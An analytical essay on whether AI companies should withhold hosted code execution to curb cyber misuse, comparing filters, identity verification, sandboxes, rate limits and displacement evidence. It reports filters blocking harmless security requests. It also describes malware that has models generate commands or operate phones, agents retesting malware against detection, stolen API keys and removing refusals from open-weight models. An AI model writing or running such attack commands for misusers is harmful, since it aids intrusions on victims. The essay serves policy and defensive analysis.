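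Here the agent loop repeated attempts quickly and automatically, which isn't possible when a person relays each result by hand. Most attempts to find a flaw fail, so a person would have spent many hours pasting results from failed attempts.

A suspected Russian espionage group used the same kind of repetition to keep its malware hidden. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if so, modified it and tested it again. A person could relay each test result to a chat model, but would first have to notice that the malware needed changing. The agents checked automatically, so new detections protected people for less time.

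More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. These cases suggest that human guidance remains useful, but the model still ran the commands in at least some of them, so they don't show that relaying commands and output by hand works just as well.

### Plain text that a program can run

Claude Code and Gemini CLI are finished agents with built-in ways to run commands. PROMPTSTEAL, the malware mentioned earlier, was much simpler. Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine in June 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model for instructions during a real operation.

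PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image-generation program. While the victim used it, it sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands as text, and PROMPTSTEAL ran them on the victim's computer to gather system information and copy documents. It then sent the results to a server the attackers controlled.

The model could not run anything itself, but the attackers' program ran its commands, so Hugging Face did not need to provide a sandbox. A company whose model returns only text therefore can't ensure that a person will read the text before a computer runs it.

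PROMPTSTEAL sent the results of the commands to the attackers and not to the model, so it was not a full agent loop. If a command failed, the model received no error message and could not correct the command. Google says the malware ran the commands "blindly". The prompts Google published were for fairly ordinary commands, so the attackers may not have needed corrections. They could have written the commands into the malware, as malware authors usually do.

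Getting its commands from a model may have made PROMPTSTEAL harder to recognise, since the commands were not in the program's code. But it also made the malware depend on an outside service. Google thinks the attackers used stolen access tokens, and if Hugging Face had cancelled them, PROMPTSTEAL would have stopped receiving commands. The case is good evidence that software can run commands a model writes, but it only weakly supports the idea that doing so made the attack more effective.

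A later program, the Android malware PROMPTSPY, also sends information back to the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed it in May 2026. PROMPTSPY sends a text description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which returns an action such as a tap or a swipe. The malware carries out the action and can then describe the new screen to the model, so no person has to report the result. Researchers already knew that PROMPTSPY used this method to keep itself running, and Google believes that its developers designed it for other tasks too.

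The 2023 penetration testers had to describe graphical screens to the model in words. PROMPTSPY automates this, at least for screens that Android can represent as text. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets, and found no apps in its official store that contained the malware.

### Who still needs a person in the loop

In the agent attacks, software did everything a person does in a relay. PROMPTSTEAL did the same, except that it didn't return the results to the model. The attackers mostly made the decisions that mattered to them themselves, such as which organisations to target and what to do with the stolen data.

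All these programs could exchange text with a model without using a chat page. Withholding hosted execution barely hinders attackers who have such access, because their own software runs the commands. It does prevent users confined to a chat window from developing and testing ordinary code without passing code and error messages back and forth themselves.

The difference matters less because attackers can buy or steal programmatic access. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. This one person tracked 42 target organisations and gained internal access to at least 14. Buying access from criminals is also risky. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but connected its customers to a different model and stole their login details.

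Attackers also need a scaffold. Klein said building one was the hardest part of the 2025 espionage campaign and required the most human work. This would have limited many less capable attackers to the chat window. By September 2026, however, Anthropic had found criminals using publicly available attack frameworks that reproduced much of that scaffold. An attacker still has to install and configure such a framework, but no longer has to design it.

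Open-weight models have reduced the advantage of closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that the software company Graphistry felt it could recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. Users can download the model and remove its safety controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended company networks is no longer limited to a few closed models. Attacks on well-defended networks may still require a better model. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware or a rented server.

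Withholding hosted execution therefore most affects people who lack the money, skill or determination to get another kind of access. This group includes many casual users and beginners, but probably not state agencies or established criminal groups. To keep a person in the loop even for these users, a company would also have to detect and block software that operates its chat page much as PROMPTSPY operates a phone.

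## What AI companies restrict, and whether withholding execution earns its cost

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let their strongest public models run code, and neither tried to keep a person involved. They restricted what the models would help with, and relaxed some of those restrictions for users who verified their identity.

### Approval for security work

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 as two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, but security teams have to apply for Mythos. Filters check Fable's traffic for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications pass a flagged cybersecurity request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

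Lovelace and colleagues used Opus 4.8 in the autonomous system that solved all three of their practice machines, so it is not a weak substitute. Rerouting a request to this older model takes away some capability, but preventing misuse still depends heavily on the older model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The equivalent at OpenAI, called Daybreak, has two.

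| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
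| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also confirm that they run background checks and control outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and to own a physical security key.

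Approval makes a large difference to what the models will answer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red users can access, completed 95.0%.

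The test counts how often a model complied, and complying is easier than producing an attack that works. At least one of the example requests that OpenAI published is also blunt, while real attackers often disguise theirs, so the 1.5% is probably too low an estimate of what a careful attacker could get from the general model.

### What the filters do with a pasted error

Anthropic has published the categories its filters used for Fable 5, the first model in the series. Ordinary debugging is a benign use, which the filters should allow, while debugging malware is prohibited. Exploit development is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic blocks until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

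The same traceback can therefore be allowed or forbidden, depending on the program that produced it. The filter works the same way whether a person or a scaffold ran the program, so the rule covers both loops.

The filter has more trouble judging fragments, because a failed web request looks like ordinary debugging even when it comes from malware, as the ScopeCreep developer's did. To address this, Anthropic uses a "safety margin", so a request passes only if it looks very clearly safe. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepts that the filters will block more harmless requests as a result.

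Security professionals notice this most. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a block in Claude Code, followed by approval a few days after applying to the verification programme. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

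Some defenders will not qualify. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certificates in offensive security. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### Code execution with the network switched off

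Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a sandbox where Claude can run commands but cannot access the internet. Anthropic's list of models that support the tool includes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the company offers execution even to models whose hacking ability worried it enough to filter their traffic. Expense is also a weak reason to withhold execution, since each organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays five cents an hour.

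The documentation also explains how to combine the sandbox with tools that run in an environment the customer controls. Code in that environment has whatever network access the customer gives it.

OpenAI provides the nearest precedent for withholding execution as a safeguard against misuse. The cloud version of Codex it launched in May 2025 could run commands but had no internet access while the model was in control. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists this restriction among the measures against harmful use because it stopped the agent from carrying out denial-of-service attacks or interactive hacking.

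It did not stop anyone from having Codex write an attack program and then running the code elsewhere. To guard against that, OpenAI relied on monitoring and on training the model to refuse. The model refused 97% of malware requests in one internal test and 98% in another.

Internet access has since become a setting. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how users of the cloud version can turn it on for all sites or only for a list of approved domains. When the agent runs on a user's own computer, network access is off by default, but the user can turn it on in a configuration file. OpenAI's warnings mostly concern prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file trick the agent into leaking data or doing damage. The limit protects users from these attacks, but a malicious user who wants to harm others can lift it.

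### What the EU code of practice asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies decide whether their models can execute code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

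The code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Its signatories commit to deciding whether the risks from such a model are acceptable and to reducing them if they are not, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm BCLP lists some of the code's examples of suitable measures, including changing the model's behaviour and giving some users access before others. Withholding code execution is not among the code's examples.

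The EU's code of practice treats tools as a source of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that companies have to consider a model's access to tools when they assess it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also asks them to take account of the software around the model. So if customers can connect a model to their own scaffolds, a company could not treat it as harmless just because the company's own chat page runs no code.

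### Five measures compared

Withholding execution is one of several ways to make misuse harder. Their effects depend on how the attacker reaches the model.

| Measure | Manual relay | Agent loop through the company's service | Open-weight model on the attacker's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and content filters | Block requests that look malicious but miss innocent-looking fragments | The same, and can interrupt a long run partway | No company filter, and users can remove trained refusals |
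| Withheld execution | Leaves the relay working | Stops code on the company's machines, but stops the loop only if software cannot reach the model | No effect |
| Identity checks | Discourage people who need to stay anonymous | The same, and can tie access to approved networks | No effect |
| Account monitoring | Covers requests and whatever the user pastes | Covers requests and all the results the scaffold returns | No effect |
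| Rate limits | Little effect, since people are slow already | Slow the loop directly, unless the attacker has many accounts | No effect beyond the limits of the hardware |

None of the five applies to open-weight models, so each is most useful while the company's model can do something that freely available models cannot. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate as zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

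A stranger could get around identity checks through a similar manual relay, in which an approved tester pastes the stranger's requests into an approved account and sends back the replies. Anthropic forbids this. With separate permission, a security firm's staff may use Claude to do work for a customer, but the customer may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Most members of the programme must also let Anthropic retain their data, which gives it some chance of noticing a breach.

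Checks tied to a device or network are harder to pass on. OpenAI says customers must connect from an approved internet address to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Either rule would have hindered the hacktivist who worked for a month on stolen keys, if those keys had belonged to approved accounts. Verification can also fail because of ordinary technical faults. OpenAI found one in its process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

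Rate limits can cause much of the same delay as a manual relay. A company could cap an account at 80 model calls an hour, the most a person can relay at 45 seconds per handoff. That cap would slow an agent working at the average pace in *TraceLab* from about 127 calls an hour to 80.

The cap would imitate a person's pace imperfectly, because software could use it around the clock and make 1,920 calls a day, while a person working eight hours could make 640. An attacker with ten accounts would also get ten times the allowance. But a cap limits scaffolds running on the attacker's own computer, which withholding hosted execution does not, and the company can raise the cap for customers it trusts.

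### The case for making people do the work

The case for withholding execution is strongest when a company offers a model only through a chat page and manages to block software that operates the page. A person then has to paste every result back into the chat. Supporters can argue that this stops some people, slows the rest, and makes it harder to attack a thousand targets at once.

Even a small dropout rate at each handoff can add up. If 1% of the remaining casual offenders gave up at each handoff, 33% would have given up after 40 handoffs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If 3% gave up each time, 70% would have. No study has measured these rates for attackers, but Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, which suggests that some people give up easily even when software does the pasting.

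During an intrusion, the extra hours also give defenders a chance to notice an odd login or change a stolen password. Pasting by hand limits how many targets even a patient attacker can handle, since pasting results from 1,000 targets could take 500 hours, which a lone criminal may not have.

Anthropic also treats friction as relevant. Its draft scale for jailbreaks has four components, including how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Another is capability gain, or how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If that gain is zero, the scoring stops, so effort doesn't count. By that logic, slowing people down makes little sense when they can get the same help from a model on their own computer.

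### What happens when a crime gets harder

The usual objection is that attackers will find another way, which criminologists call displacement. An offender who meets an obstacle may commit the crime at another place or time, against another target, or by another method.

Researchers have studied crime displacement mainly for situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make crime harder or riskier. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 observations of possible side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Diffusion means that crime also fell where the measure did not directly apply. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the size of the effects,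 when crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. The review is still good evidence that blocking one route to a crime can prevent it, because offenders don't always take another. Many offenders respond to opportunity, and some do nothing when it goes away. That probably applies to some chat users as well, such as a bored teenager who asks for an attack program, gets three errors in a row and gives up.

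The comparison with burglary is weaker when the person is willing to make an effort. A burglar who faces a new lock has to find another house, and may not know the next neighbourhood. A chat user who can't run code on the company's machines already has a computer that can run it. Displacement here means changing the method but keeping the same target. The user runs the code and pastes any error back into the chat, which takes 45 seconds each time.

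Workarounds also spread more easily than burglary skills. Each burglar has to learn to pick locks, but once one programmer publishes a scaffold, anyone can download it. The program in the Kaikatsu case reportedly circulated in a group chat.

The studies also count crimes, but a few attackers may cause most of the harm from cyberattacks. Suppose that out of 100 attackers, ten skilled ones cause 90% of the damage, and withholding execution stops 60 of the other 90. The number of attackers falls by 60%, but the damage falls by less than 7%. Guerette and Bowers' findings would then be a poor guide to how much harm withholding execution prevents, even though they would be a fair guide to how many people give up.

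Diffusion of benefits may also occur online if attackers who hear that companies read their traffic and ban accounts avoid these services more than they need to. But that effect would come from monitoring, which a company can do whether or not it runs the user's code.

### Who pays for the friction

Critics of withholding execution can point out that most of the attacks in which software ran the model's commands did not depend on hosted execution. The attackers who do the most damage are also the most likely to have a computer, a scaffold and access to an API.

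Withholding execution would mostly hurt honest users, because many people use chat models for programming and almost none of them are likely to be writing malware. A 40-turn job would take each of them about half an hour longer. Beginners would lose more than that, because many have nowhere else to run a program.

They would also lose a safety measure. OpenAI points out in its addendum that if Codex ran on a user's own computer, its mistakes could delete files or change settings. The cloud sandbox protected the user's files from such mistakes. A company that withholds hosted execution pushes people to run the same code on their own computers, where they keep their photographs and saved passwords.

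Participants in Tang and colleagues' contest usually ran commands immediately, which suggests that a person who has to run each command may not read it first. OpenAI now recommends a different check for approved security users of Codex, in which software reviews any action that needs extra permissions and can block it before it runs.

Finally, the company would no longer see the code run in its sandbox. This loss is limited, because the sandbox has no internet access and attackers have little reason to test malware on the company's own machines. Critics can claim a bigger loss if the rule drives attackers to open-weight models.

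### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restricting a capability can reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They argue that such a restriction is justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Withholding execution does reasonably well on the first condition, since cyberattacks can do serious harm. Whether it meets the second is arguable, but filters miss fragments and bans often come after the damage, so companies have reason to want another safeguard. It fails the third badly, because a rule against running code treats an accountant adding up expenses the same as a criminal fixing malware. Both need to run code and see the errors.

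A rough calculation shows how much targeting matters. Let U be the number of honest users for each attacker, t the average time that a measure costs an honest user, and s the share of attackers it stops. Then:

hours lost per attacker stopped = U × t / s

Suppose there are 10,000 honest users for each attacker. If withholding execution delays each honest user by half an hour and stops 20% of attackers, honest users lose 25,000 hours for every attacker stopped. Suppose instead that a content filter wrongly interrupts 1% of honest users, delays each of those by two hours, and stops half of the attackers. Honest users then lose an average of 0.02 hours each, which totals 400 hours for every attacker stopped.

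These inputs are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The filter could stop far fewer than half of attackers, but given the other assumptions, it would be the more expensive measure only if it stopped fewer than 1%. At $50 an hour, 25,000 hours comes to $1.25 million, which would be cheap if the attacker would otherwise have shut down a hospital. However, the half hour covers only one job, and honest users would lose another half hour on the next.

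Some existing measures fit Anderljung and Hazell's test better. A sandbox without internet access prevents attacks launched from the company's machines and still lets the accountant add up expenses. The verification programmes mostly burden people who do security work, who at least get something in return. The burden is heaviest for independent researchers and small firms, but most programmers never encounter it.

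A company could also withhold execution only from selected accounts, such as those its filters have flagged several times. Few honest users would be affected. But if the evidence against an account is strong, the company can ban it, which also stops the user from pasting error messages back by hand. Selective withholding would be useful mainly in doubtful cases, where a ban would be too harsh and the user may well be a student doing homework on network security.
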